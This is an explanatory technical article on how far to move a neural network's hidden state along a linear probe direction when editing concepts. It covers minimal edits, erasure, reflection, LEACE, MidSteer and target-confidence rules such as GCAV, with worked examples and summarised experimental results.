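# How far to move a hidden state across a linear concept boundary

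## Hidden states, linear probes and the size of an edit

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a new list on, and the last list becomes the output, such as a diagnosis, a species or the next word of a text. Researchers can test whether a concept such as "fracture", "has stripes" or "true statement" is detectable at one layer by fitting a small classifier, called a linear probe, to that layer's numbers. If it is, they can use the same classifier to try to change the concept, by shifting the numbers until the classifier gives the opposite answer and then running the remaining layers on the shifted numbers. Researchers differ in how they decide how far to shift. Some stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes, some continue until it assigns a high probability to the new answer, some apply one fixed shift to every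 input, and some choose the distance based on the network's final outputs.

### From hidden state to probability

The hidden state, written h, is the vector of activations at one layer for one input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate hidden state for each token at each layer, so the researcher must choose both a token and a layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the last token of the text and a layer just under halfway through the network. In Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google, h has 2,304 entries.

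To build a linear probe, one collects inputs with and without the concept, runs them through the network, records h for each and fits a linear classifier to the records. The probe has one weight for every entry of h, gathered in a vector w, and a single bias b. Its score is

s = w·h + b,

where w·h means: multiply each entry of h by its weight and add up the results. A positive score means "concept present", a negative one "concept absent". The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability,

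p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

so that a score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The curve flattens at both ends. Between s = 7 and s = 8 the probability rises by less than a thousandth.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as measuring instruments. They fitted a probe at each of many layers of an image classifier to predict the image's category. In the network ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. They compared probes to thermometers and took care that the measurement never influenced the network. Editing a hidden state along a probe's weights uses the probe for something it wasn't trained to do.

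### Distance to the boundary

The probe boundary is the set of hidden states with s = 0. It is a line if h has two entries, a plane if h has three, and a flat surface of 2,303 dimensions if h has 2,304. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary. Following common practice, the 2023 paper *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* summarises the boundary by this vector and takes it to point in the direction of the concept, up to a sign.

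Dividing w by its length ‖w‖ gives the concept direction u = w/‖w‖, a vector of length one. An edit of size t replaces h with h + t·u. What happens to the score follows in one line:

w·(h + t·u) + b = s + t(w·w)/‖w‖ = s + t‖w‖.

Moving a hidden state one unit along u therefore adds ‖w‖ to the score, wherever the state started. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to set the size of its edits to language models.

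The identity also gives the distance to the boundary. The score reaches zero at t = −s/‖w‖, so the boundary lies |s|/‖w‖ away along u. This is the shortest distance to the boundary because a displacement d changes the score by w·d, which is at most ‖w‖‖d‖, with equality only when d points the same way as w (the same holds, with the signs reversed, for lowering the score). The signed distance is s/‖w‖, which is positive on the "present" side and negative on the "absent" side.

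Symbols vary between papers. Gao and colleagues write α for the edit size t. Sadeghi and Becker write a‖h‖, so at a given strength a, their edits are larger for hidden states with larger norms.

An example in which hidden states have only two entries can be worked out on paper. Let w = (3, 4) and b = 0. Then ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5 and u = (0.6, 0.8), so moving one unit along u raises the score by five points. Take three inputs, A, B and C, which could be X-rays with "fracture" as the concept.

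| Input | Hidden state h | Score s | Probability p | Signed distance s/‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 1) | −6 + 4 = −2 | 0.12 | −0.4 |
| B | (−4, 1) | −12 + 4 = −8 | 0.0003 | −1.6 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.999 | +1.4 |

The probe classifies A and B as "absent" and C as "present". A is 0.4 from the boundary. B is four times as far away, at 1.6, but its probability is about 350 times smaller than A's. C is 1.4 from the boundary on the other side, so removing the concept from it would require a negative t.

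Changing the length of w also changes the probability without changing the distance. If the weights double to (6, 8), the boundary stays where it was and A is still 0.4 away from it, but A's score is now −4 and its probability 0.018. The training data may not determine the length of w. Probes often have few examples and thousands of dimensions, so a flat boundary can separate the two classes perfectly. Gao and colleagues explain that logistic regression, the usual way to fit such a probe, can then keep improving its fit by lengthening w without limit. They prevent this with a ridge penalty, which is a cost on the squared length of w, and choose its strength on held-out examples. A probe's 99% therefore depends partly on the penalty. They also fit the probe to rescaled activations and convert the weights back before any edit, because the later layers take h in its original units.

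### Why people edit hidden states

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) gives the example of a doctor who works with a chest X-ray classifier. The doctor sees a fracture that the network has missed and wants to enter the finding so that the network's prediction changes accordingly. She might do this rather than override the prediction herself because the relationships between findings and predictions may be nonlinear, and the network may have learned ones she does not know. In a simpler example, a network labels a photograph of a grizzly bear "otter", a person corrects attributes such as "fierce" and "timid", and the label changes to "grizzly bear". The procedure fits a probe on a small labelled set, finds a hidden state close to the original whose probe output agrees with the corrected attributes, and runs the remaining layers from that state.

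Other researchers edit hidden states to steer a language model's behaviour without retraining it, or to test whether a network uses a concept. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) tests this in networks that recognise individual animals. It shifts hidden states along a biological attribute to see whether the animals the network retrieves as matches shift along that attribute too.

A developer who can build the network from scratch can make its concepts directly editable by using a concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The network first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its final prediction from that list alone. If a radiologist notices that the "bone spur" in a knee X-ray is an artefact, they can correct the predicted value, and the final prediction updates. In the paper's simulations, supplying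 the true values of two concepts cut the error in the predicted arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. This approach requires concept labels for the training data, whereas Laguna and colleagues need only a small labelled validation set.

An ordinary network has no such slot to overwrite. Koh and colleagues raised this as an objection to probes, arguing that even if some combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change only that concept.

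The question of size also arises for some bottleneck models. Two of the three versions that Koh and colleagues trained to identify bird species pass raw concept scores to the final predictor. A plain "yes" has no fixed value among these scores, so the researchers used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no", a choice they described as ad hoc. When they passed on probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without any correction rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

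### Probe flips, output flips and side effects

An edit to an ordinary network can have three kinds of effect. A probe flip is a change in the probe's answer. An output flip is a change in the network's final prediction or behaviour, which is what the doctor wanted. Side effects are changes in outputs that the edit was not meant to affect.

The score moves by t‖w‖, so a large enough edit in the right direction always flips the probe. Gao and colleagues set a much stricter target, a probe probability of 0.9999 or 0.0001, and separately report how often their edits reach it. The success rate was 1.000 in both directions on all four of their datasets. This is little more than a check on the algebra, and it doesn't measure how the edits affected the text the model then generated.

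Whether the output flips depends on the layers after the edit, which do not include the probe. Suppose, for simplicity, that the final prediction depends on h through a single linear score r·h. The edit changes this score by t(r·u). If r points roughly the same way as w, the prediction moves in the same direction as the probe's score. If r is perpendicular to w, no edit along u, however large, changes the prediction, and if the two point in opposing directions, the prediction moves the wrong way. Any other output with weights q changes by t(q·u), whether or not that change is wanted. Real networks are not linear after the edited layer, so this sketch is reliable only for small edits, but it shows that the three outcomes depend on different vectors.

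The prediction also has its own threshold, which need not be at s = 0. An edit may therefore change the output before it reaches the probe boundary, or leave the output unchanged even when it goes well past the boundary.

A good probe can end up with weights that the later layers ignore. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, explains that probes detect correlations in hidden states, not causal variables. For example, if most of the fractures in a training set came from one hospital's scanner, a probe could score well by picking up traces of the scanner. Moving a hidden state along those weights would strengthen the traces and raise the probe's fracture score, but it might not change the model's diagnosis.

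Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a gap of this kind in Gemma 2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of the model. From layer 5 onward, a probe perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). The difference between the two groups' average hidden states also separated them perfectly. But when the researchers added that difference to the hidden state to increase refusals, the model refused less and made up more answers. They also built a second detecting direction from the model's output weights. Both directions separated the groups almost perfectly but were about 83 degrees apart, so high accuracy does not determine the direction.

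The same researchers found that one direction could both detect and control whether the model wraps data in markdown code fences. They took that direction from the output weights as well, so its effect on the output is less surprising than a probe's would be. Laguna and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks when correcting concepts in ordinary networks, which improved predictions on animal photographs but not on chest X-rays. They suggest that the X-ray networks may not rely strongly on those concepts.

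Sadeghi and Becker measure an edit's side effects by running the model on neutral sentences with and without the edit and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the next token. They use the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, which is zero when the edit leaves those probabilities unchanged. Because a stronger push changes more than the target concept, they compare directions only at the same level of side effect. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best one for steering. (An edit of length t along a direction at an angle θ to w raises the probe score by t‖w‖cos θ, so the directions that steer better can move the probe less.) They caution that two edits that disturb neutral text equally may still disturb a particular task to different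 degrees.

In an X-ray classifier, an edit that adds a fracture may also change the score for another finding. If the weights for "edema" overlap with those for "fracture", the edema score shifts in proportion to t. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* includes a separate diagnostic because a large edit can also degrade the hidden state without meaningfully moving the retrieved animals toward the intended attribute.

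## Moving the shortest distance to the probe's boundary

The minimal edit moves a hidden state h to the nearest point on the probe's boundary. The aim is to change one concept and leave everything else as close as possible to what the network computed. A researcher usually doesn't know which other outputs will matter or how they depend on h, but she can control how far she moves it. If no output changes by more than K per unit of distance, an edit of length t changes each output by at most Kt, so the shortest edit has the lowest upper bound. Because Kt is only an upper bound, a longer edit in another direction may do less harm in a given case. Which edit is shortest also depends on how one measures distance.

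The size of the minimal edit also depends on the input. A hidden state near the boundary gets a small edit, and one already on the wanted side gets none. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, object to the usual practice of editing every input the same way, because it makes the model worse on inputs that needed no steering. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that in a simplified language model, the probability of most next tokens rises to a peak and then falls as an edit grows, and that the peak's position depends on the preceding text. This supports sizing each edit separately, but it doesn't show that the edit should stop at the probe's boundary.

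### Deriving the edit

Write h' for the edited state. The problem is to minimise ‖h' − h‖² subject to w·h' + b = 0. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles the constraint by adding it, times an unknown number λ, to the quantity to be minimised:

L = ‖h' − h‖² + λ(w·h' + b).

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to every entry of h' is zero:

2(h' − h) + λw = 0, so h' = h − (λ/2)w.

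The edit must therefore run along w. Putting this h' into the constraint gives s − (λ/2)‖w‖² = 0, so λ = 2s/‖w‖² and

h' = h − (s/‖w‖²)w.

This minimum is the only one because squared distance is bowl-shaped and the boundary is flat. The edit size is t = −s/‖w‖, which agrees with the distance derived earlier.

In the X-ray example, w = (3, 4) and ‖w‖² = 25. Input A has a score of −2, so its edit is (2/25)(3, 4) = (0.24, 0.32). This moves A from (−2, 1) to (−1.76, 1.32), where its score is −5.28 + 5.28 = 0. Input B's edit is (0.96, 1.28), which moves B to (−3.04, 2.28).

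Input C has a score of 7. If the wanted value is "present", the edit only has to satisfy w·h' + b ≥ 0. C already satisfies this, so the shortest edit has length zero. If the doctor wanted "absent", the edit would move C to (0.16, −0.12).

### DeepFool and the nearest boundary of a curved classifier

The same formula appears in work on fooling image classifiers. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to an image's pixels that makes a network mislabel the image. The classifier is the whole network, so its boundary is curved, and applying the formula once would usually miss it.

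The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximates the network's score at the current image by a linear function, using the gradient in place of w. It moves the image to the boundary of that linear function, computes a new gradient there and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it calculates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and moves toward the nearest one. The procedure is greedy, and they note that it may not find the shortest move. With a linear probe, the approximation and repetition are unnecessary because the first step lands exactly on the boundary.

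An image on the boundary has not yet changed class, so they multiplied the final edit by 1.02 to overshoot the boundary slightly.

For the network GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool edit was 0.19% of the image's length as a vector. The fast gradient sign method, an earlier attack that takes less computation, needed 4.7%. Part of that gap arises because DeepFool sizes each edit separately, while the earlier method in this comparison used a single step size for all images, the smallest that caused 90% of them to be mislabelled. The two methods also move in different directions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from sizing.

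Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted short edits because such edits fool the classifier. In their example, the network's label changes from "whale" to "turtle", though a person still sees a whale. Moving a hidden state along the shortest path to a probe's boundary could likewise change the probe's answer but little else that the network computes about the concept.

### Moving a language model into an allowed region

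In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) applied the shortest edit to language models while they generate text. They fitted a probe at each layer for toxicity, negative sentiment or the language of the text (English or Spanish). The user chooses a range of allowed probe probabilities. For each new token, at every layer after the eighth, the method computes the probe's probability and leaves the hidden state unchanged unless the probability falls outside the range. In that case, it moves the state just far enough to bring the probability to the nearest edge of the range.

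Suppose the upper edge is a probability p. The sigmoid gives p at a score of ln(p/(1 − p)), so a state above the edge needs an edit of size

t = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − s)/‖w‖.

When p = 0.5, the logarithm is zero and this is the minimal edit. The proof extends the Lagrange argument to inequalities. For each edge of the range, either the edited state lies on that edge or the edge's multiplier is zero. When both multipliers are zero, the state does not move.

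Each edit is the shortest possible at its own layer, but the edits together may not have the smallest total length. Cheng and Amo Alonso first formulated the problem as minimising the total squared length over all edited layers, accounting for each edit's effect on later layers. This problem has no closed-form solution because those layers are nonlinear, so they solved it separately at each layer. A slightly longer early edit might make several later ones unnecessary, but this method would not find it.

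They tested the method on versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The edited states always landed in the chosen range, which follows from the algebra. The text stayed about as natural as the unedited models' text, measured by its predictability under another language model. Turning English prompts into Spanish text worked almost perfectly in Llama and Mistral, with an average probability of Spanish near 0.99. Toxicity and negativity fell steadily as the allowed range moved down, but even the most extreme settings did not eliminate them.

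The best results came from an allowed probability range of 0 to 0.005. A probability of 0.005 corresponds to a score of about −5.3, so these edits took the shortest path to a region that begins well past the probe's boundary at s = 0. The results support skipping inputs that need no edit and sizing the other edits individually, but not stopping at the boundary. The comparison with rival methods can't isolate the effect of distance, because those methods also moved the hidden states in different directions.

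### Flipping a concept and erasing it

Suppose we apply h' = h − (s/‖w‖²)w to every input, whatever its score and whatever value is wanted. A and B land where they did before, and C now moves to the boundary as well. The probe outputs 0.5 for all three, so its output no longer distinguishes the X-ray it had classified as "fracture" from the other two. This operation, called erasure, removes the probe's evidence about the concept without adding evidence for the opposite value.

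*Null It Out* (2020) uses such a projection to remove protected attributes from a model's internal representations. It projects onto the surface w·h = 0, which is the probe boundary when b = 0, and shows that this projection changes distances between representations the least among comparable projections. *Shielded Representations* (2023) gets the same update by penalising half the squared difference between log p and log(1 − p). That difference is the score s, so the penalty is s²/2, and one gradient step with step size 1/‖w‖² gives h − (s/‖w‖²)w.

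Removing the information one probe uses does not erase the concept, because several directions may each carry part of it. *Null It Out* reports that a newly trained classifier can often still recover the attribute after one projection. Its remedy is to fit a new probe to the projected states, project again and repeat. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 such rounds with a single projection based on the average states of the two groups. The single projection hid the attribute from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the remaining information less.

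There is also a way to switch the concept with the same formula, which Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, describe as a reflection. It doubles the projection, so each state passes through the boundary and ends up equally far away on the other side. (They take the direction from the difference between group averages and not from a probe, but the geometry is the same.)

| Input | Original score | Minimal edit to "present" | Erasure | Reflection |
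|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| B | −8 | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| C | +7 | +7 (no edit) | 0 | −7 |

Reflection gives A a probability of 0.88 and B one of 0.9997, so B goes from the most confident "absent" classification to the most confident "present" one. Reflection also reverses the classification of C, which already had the wanted value.

### Least disturbance over a whole distribution

The minimal edit is the shortest for each input. *LEACE* (2023) instead finds a single rule for erasing a concept that, applied to all hidden states, changes them least on average. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average hidden state is the same with and without the concept. (A convex loss is a bowl-shaped measure of prediction error, such as the one used to fit logistic regression.) The rule therefore makes the two averages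 equal with the smallest mean squared change.

For a yes-or-no concept the solution has a short form. Let μ be the average hidden state, Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of h vary together, and δ the average state with the concept minus the average state without it. If Σ is invertible, the rule is

h' = h − c(h)δ, with c(h) = a·(h − μ) and a = Σ⁻¹δ/(δ·Σ⁻¹δ).

Every state moves along δ by an amount c(h) that depends on the input. Because a·δ = 1, the gap between the two averages shrinks from δ to 0. Of all the vectors a that satisfy a·δ = 1, this one gives c(h) the smallest variance, and hence the smallest mean squared movement. The vector a, which determines how far each state moves, usually points in a different direction from δ, so the projection is oblique, whereas the minimal edit uses w for both direction and distance. Unlike the single-input edit, the rule based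 on a and δ remains optimal under every measure of distance that comes from an inner product.

An edit that makes the averages equal leaves some information behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank pairs of examples better than chance afterward, because ranking depends on more than the averages. Nonlinear classifiers may also detect the remaining information.

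Gaintseva and colleagues extend the idea from erasing a concept to switching it. Their first rule, LEACE-Switch, changes the gap between the averages from δ to −δ. The least disturbing way to do this is to double the erasing edit, which gives h' = h − 2c(h)δ. This edit reduces to reflection when the hidden states have zero mean, unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Hidden states rarely meet these conditions, so reflection usually disturbs them more than necessary.

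LEACE-Switch assumes that every example belongs either to the concept or to its opposite, and that the user wants the swap in both directions. The first assumption fails for "horse" and "motorcycle" because most pictures show neither. The second may fail too, since someone who wants to replace horses with motorcycles may not want existing motorcycles turned into horses.

MidSteer drops both assumptions. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the covariances of the hidden state with the source label ("horse") and the target label ("motorcycle"). Each is proportional to the difference between the average state with that concept and without it. The rule requires the edited states to have the covariance δ₂ with the source label, and the least disturbing solution is

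h' = h + c₁(h)(δ₂ − δ₁),

where c₁ is the earlier c computed with δ₁. States with strong evidence of "horse" move towards "motorcycle", and states with little such evidence barely move. The rule needs δ₁ to be nonzero, so the source concept must leave a linear trace at the chosen layer. All the constraints concern averages, and nothing guarantees that a particular horse crosses any boundary. The minimal edit does give a guarantee for each input, though only about the probe.

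Gaintseva and colleagues tested the rules on SDXL, an image generator. They scored how well the pictures matched the word "motorcycle", using a model that compares images with text:

| Rule | Prompts for horses | Prompts for motorcycles |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.1 | 70.7 |
| Reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 |

All three turned horses into motorcycles. Reflection and LEACE-Switch also turned motorcycles into horses, as their symmetry implies, while MidSteer left them almost unchanged.

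The MidSteer results on safety-related concepts are less clear evidence for small edits. In Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer cut a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 without lowering the helpfulness score, while the best LEACE-Switch result was 0.344. But MidSteer reached 0.281 at five times the strength that the theorem identifies as least disturbing. At the same setting in SDXL, it cut a violence score from 99.6 to 6.0 but changed the pictures more than either alternative did. The nominal strengths also aren't equivalent across methods, since a setting of five is five times the derived switch for MidSteer but two and a half times for the others, whose full switch is at two.

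### The undecided state at the boundary

For an input on the wrong side of the boundary, the minimal edit and erasure produce the same hidden state. If a doctor wants to record a fracture in X-ray A, the edit removes the evidence for "no fracture" but adds none for "fracture", so the probe assigns a fracture a probability of 0.5.

In exact arithmetic, the probe's answer then depends on a convention, such as counting s = 0 as "present", but on a computer it depends on rounding. Language models often run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps about eight binary digits. A's edited state (−1.76, 1.32) is rounded to (−1.7578125, 1.3203125), which has a score of about +0.008, so the probe's answer is "present". B's edited state (−3.04, 2.28) is rounded to (−3.046875, 2.28125), which has a score of about −0.016, so the probe's answer is "absent". Because of rounding, the same edit flips the probe's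 answer for one X-ray but not the other.

Defenders of the minimal edit reply that a small margin solves this. They require a score of m, slightly above zero, instead of s = 0, so the edit becomes t = (m − s)/‖w‖. This adds m/‖w‖ to the distance for every input that needs an edit, and inputs that already score above m stay where they are.

Rounding sets a lower limit on m. In this example, it can shift A's score by at most 0.03 and B's by at most 0.06, so a margin of 0.06 is enough for both. DeepFool's 2% overshoot would also work here, since it takes A to a score of 0.04 and B to 0.16. But that overshoot is proportional to the starting distance, so a state that starts very close to the boundary gets almost no margin, while a fixed m gives every state the same margin.

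Uncertainty about the boundary usually calls for a larger margin than rounding does, because a probe fitted to a different sample of X-rays would have somewhat different weights and a different bias. If refitting changed b from 0 to −0.5, A's edited state would score −0.5 and count as "absent" again. One can refit the probe on many resampled training sets, measure how far the boundary moves near the edited states, and choose a margin that covers most of that movement. Here a shift of 0.5 in the score is 0.1 in distance, so covering it would lengthen A's edit from 0.4 to 0.5.

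Neither calculation guarantees that the network's prediction will flip, because both concern only the probe. To make the margin reflect the prediction, a researcher has to calibrate it on the accuracy of the network's outputs. She should also state the margin as a distance, because the distance a given score represents depends on the length of w.

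## Moving until the probe reaches a chosen confidence

A small margin protects the probe's answer against rounding and refitting, but it leaves the hidden state close to the boundary, where the probe gives "absent" and "present" about equal probability. Few real X-rays may have hidden states there. In the running example, input C has a fracture score of 7. If other fractured X-rays have similar scores, then A, edited to a score of 0.06, resembles neither them nor the healthy ones. The argument for overshooting is that the layers after the edit were trained on hidden states from real inputs, so they are more likely to treat the edited state as a fracture if it lies where the hidden states of fractured X-rays usually lie.

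Concept bottleneck models give this argument some support. Koh and colleagues trained the final predictor of one version on the true concept values, which are also the values a person enters as corrections. They trained the final predictors of two other versions on values the network itself had predicted. On knee X-rays, the version trained on true values had the lowest error once the researchers had corrected all ten concepts, though it did slightly worse than the others without corrections. They attribute this to the different distributions of true and predicted values, since each final predictor does best on the kind of values it was trained on. The later layers of an ordinary network were trained on unedited hidden states, so the same reasoning favours edits that land among such states, but it doesn't establish whether a probe's confidence shows where those states are.

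### From a probability to a distance

Let p* be the target confidence, the probe probability that the edited state must reach. The score that gives this probability is logit(p*) = ln(p*/(1 − p*)), the inverse of the sigmoid. Because an edit of size t changes the score from s to s + t‖w‖, the required size is

t = (logit(p*) − s)/‖w‖.

LiSeCo used this formula for the edges of its allowed range, and the margin m in the previous section is logit(p*) under another name. Splitting the fraction separates two distances:

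t = −s/‖w‖ + logit(p*)/‖w‖.

The first term is the minimal edit. The second is the distance travelled beyond the boundary, which is the same for every input that starts on the wrong side.

In the X-ray example, ‖w‖ = 5 and logit(0.95) = 2.94. A therefore needs an edit of length (2.94 + 2)/5 = 0.99, and B needs an edit of length (2.94 + 8)/5 = 2.19.

| Target confidence p* | Required score | Edit to A | Edit to B | Edit to C |
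|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.60 | none |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 2.19 | none |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.32 | 2.52 | none |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 2.24 | 3.44 | 0.44 |

Raising the target from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds less than a hundredth to the probability but doubles the distance beyond the boundary, from 0.92 to 1.84. Near certainty, each additional nine in the target adds about 2.3 to the required score, which here adds 0.46 to the distance. The extra distance is proportionally largest for inputs that start close to the boundary. At a target of 0.95, A moves 2.5 times as far as in its minimal edit, and B moves 1.4 times as far.

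All the edited states end at the same score, whereas real fractured X-rays have a range of scores. A batch of edited states therefore varies less along u than a batch of real ones, even if the target is typical. Reflection would keep variation in the scores. In directions perpendicular to u, A and B keep their original values, including any other traces of a healthy bone.

### Editing only the inputs that miss the target

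Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, applied the target-confidence formula to text generation. Their method, GCAV, chooses the smallest edit for which the probe probability is at least p* when adding a concept, or at most p* when removing one. They write ε for the edit size. In the notation used here, the solutions are

- adding: t = max(0, (logit(p*) − s)/‖w‖),
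- removing: t = min(0, (logit(p*) − s)/‖w‖).

An input that already meets the target gets no edit. Suppose a doctor wants to remove "fracture" with a target of 0.05, which corresponds to a score of −2.94. B, at −8, stays where it is. C moves by −1.99, and A, at −2, moves by −0.19 even though the probe already classifies it as "absent".

To train the probe, Zhang and colleagues collect about 100 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that leads to toxic text and one that leads to harmless text, and record the model's hidden states. One version, GCAV-Input, labels each state by its prompt. The other, GCAV-Output, keeps only the prompts whose responses contain or lack the concept as intended, so its labels follow the model's behaviour more closely.

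They tested both on Llama-2-7b-chat with 1,000 highly toxic prompts and rated the continuations with the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer. The rival method ActAdd adds a vector of fixed size, computed from a pair of prompts.

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat, toxicity | Llama-2-7b, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.181 | 0.415 |
| ActAdd | 0.162 | 0.403 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 | 0.349 |
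| GCAV-Output | 0.088 | 0.396 |

GCAV did better than the fixed shift on both models. It also did better at continuing a negative film review in a positive tone. In the chat model, GCAV-Output succeeded 56% of the time and ActAdd 42%, though simply prompting for positive text reached 53%.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from sizing each edit separately, because ActAdd also moves the hidden states in a different direction. The two versions of GCAV use the same sizing rule and differ only in the examples used to train the probe. In the chat model, switching those examples changed toxicity by 0.035, nearly as much as the 0.039 gap between ActAdd and GCAV-Input. In the base model, the two versions ranked in the opposite order. The choice of the probe's training examples can therefore matter about as much as all the differences between GCAV and ActAdd's fixed shift.

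Zhang and colleagues argue for setting the edit size separately for each prompt because prompts differ in toxicity, so one preset strength will overcorrect some and undercorrect others. They found that GCAV made larger edits for more toxic prompts. The formula always gives larger edits for higher probe scores, so this result mainly confirms that the probe's score tracks an independent rating of toxicity.

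The method extends to several concepts at once. Each concept i has its own probe, direction uᵢ and target, and the solver looks for the edit sizes with the smallest total Σ|tᵢ| that satisfy every probe together. For a concept to be added, the condition is

wᵢ·(h + Σⱼ tⱼuⱼ) + bᵢ ≥ logit(pᵢ*).

This condition is linear in the edit sizes. It also accounts for overlap between directions. If moving toward "sports" lowers the score for "formal", the edit along the "formal" direction must be large enough to compensate.

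To test this, Zhang and colleagues increased the strength of "sports" while holding the settings for formality and positive sentiment constant. The text became more relevant to sports, and the other two measures stayed fairly stable, improving slightly. With ActAdd, relevance to sports hardly changed, while formality and sentiment varied considerably. The constraints protect only concepts that have a probe, so they can't prevent side effects on other concepts.

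### Edits with a target of 0.9999

Gao and colleagues sized their edits with the GCAV rule. Their target probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001 correspond to scores of 9.21 and −9.21. For each prompt, they went through up to 26 layers in order and edited the last token's hidden state at each layer where it missed the target. In three of the eight runs, they skipped layers whose probes had low accuracy on held-out examples.

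Because such edits always reach the target, the useful figures are how often an edit was needed and how large it was. The table covers four datasets: true and false statements (CounterFact), hate speech (HateXplain), sarcastic headlines (Sarcasm) and sentences with positive or negative sentiment (STSA). "Share edited" is the proportion of layer–prompt pairs (one prompt at one layer) that received an edit.

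| Dataset and direction | Share edited | Median size | 90th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, toward truth | 56% | 6.9 | 59.3 | 81.5 |
| CounterFact, away from truth | 83% | 10.5 | 66.5 | 97.5 |
| HateXplain, toward hate | 65% | 6.8 | 49.0 | 67.5 |
| HateXplain, away from hate | 54% | 4.7 | 24.5 | 249.0 |
| Sarcasm, toward sarcasm | 72% | 8.8 | 28.0 | 143.0 |
| Sarcasm, away from sarcasm | 63% | 6.2 | 30.8 | 211.0 |
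| STSA, toward positive | 79% | 12.4 | 29.3 | 130.0 |
| STSA, away from positive | 62% | 3.6 | 21.3 | 184.0 |

Both hate-speech runs started from neutral text, but a surprisingly large share of layer–prompt pairs needed no edit to reach an extreme target. About 35% needed none to reach a hate probability of 0.9999, and about 46% needed none to reach 0.0001 in the opposite run. Edits at earlier layers may have moved some of these states to the target. If most reached it without those edits, the probes give neutral text hate probabilities near 1 at some layers and near 0 at others. A probability of 0.9999 would then not indicate that the concept is strongly present.

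The largest edits occurred in a few layers, mostly late ones. In the run that moved hidden states away from hate, the median edit at layer 26 was 249, equal to the largest edit in the whole run, while no other layer had a median above 35. Differences between prompts can't explain that gap, but the scaling of the probe's weights may. Gao and colleagues convert the weights back to the original units by dividing each one by the spread of the corresponding activation. A layer with widely spread activations therefore tends to have a short w, which makes its edits larger because edit size is inversely proportional to ‖w‖. An edit of 249 could be moderate for a layer whose hidden states are thousands of units long and destructive for one where they are much shorter.

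To see how edits affected the generated text, Gao and colleagues ran 100 neutral film-review prompts three times each and had another language model judge the results without knowing which method had produced them. They compared their direction with one from Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), which averages over many probes, and sized both edits by the same rule. Of the 300 cases, 160 were fully valid under every condition. The judge gave these cases scores from 1 to 10:

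| Edit | Strength of the wanted sentiment | Quality of the text | How natural it reads | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 | – | – | 5.61 |
| GCS direction | 2.14 | 7.88 | 7.89 | 5.76 |
| RAPTOR direction | 2.88 | 7.91 | 7.93 | 6.05 |

Moving along the RAPTOR direction made the output express the target sentiment more strongly without lowering its quality. Because both directions used the same rule for how far to move, the test doesn't show whether a target confidence of 0.95 works better or worse than a more extreme one. A sentiment strength of 2.88 out of 10 is also low, given how confident the rule makes the probe. The quality scores may understate the damage because they exclude the 140 cases that weren't fully valid under every condition.

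In one example that Gao and colleagues print, the generated text doesn't match the probe's result. They pushed a neutral sentence about social media toward hate speech, and every final probe probability for hate in that run was at least 0.9999. Yet the model wrote that understanding diverse perspectives makes society more inclusive. This is a single example from a sanity check.

### Trading confidence against distance

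Laguna and colleagues approach the size of the edit through an optimisation problem. In its strict form, one looks for the closest hidden state at which the probe's output equals the wanted value. If that value is 1, a probe with a sigmoid has no such state, because its probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. They therefore minimise a sum:

λ × concept loss + distance between h and h'.

The concept loss measures how much the probe's output differs from the wanted value. The researcher chooses λ, a positive weight unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier in the previous section. A larger λ allows a larger edit to bring the probe's output closer to the wanted value. The search starts from h and takes small steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, until the steps become negligible or their number reaches a set limit. Laguna and colleagues used λ = 0.8 in their main experiments as an average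 case and did not tune it.

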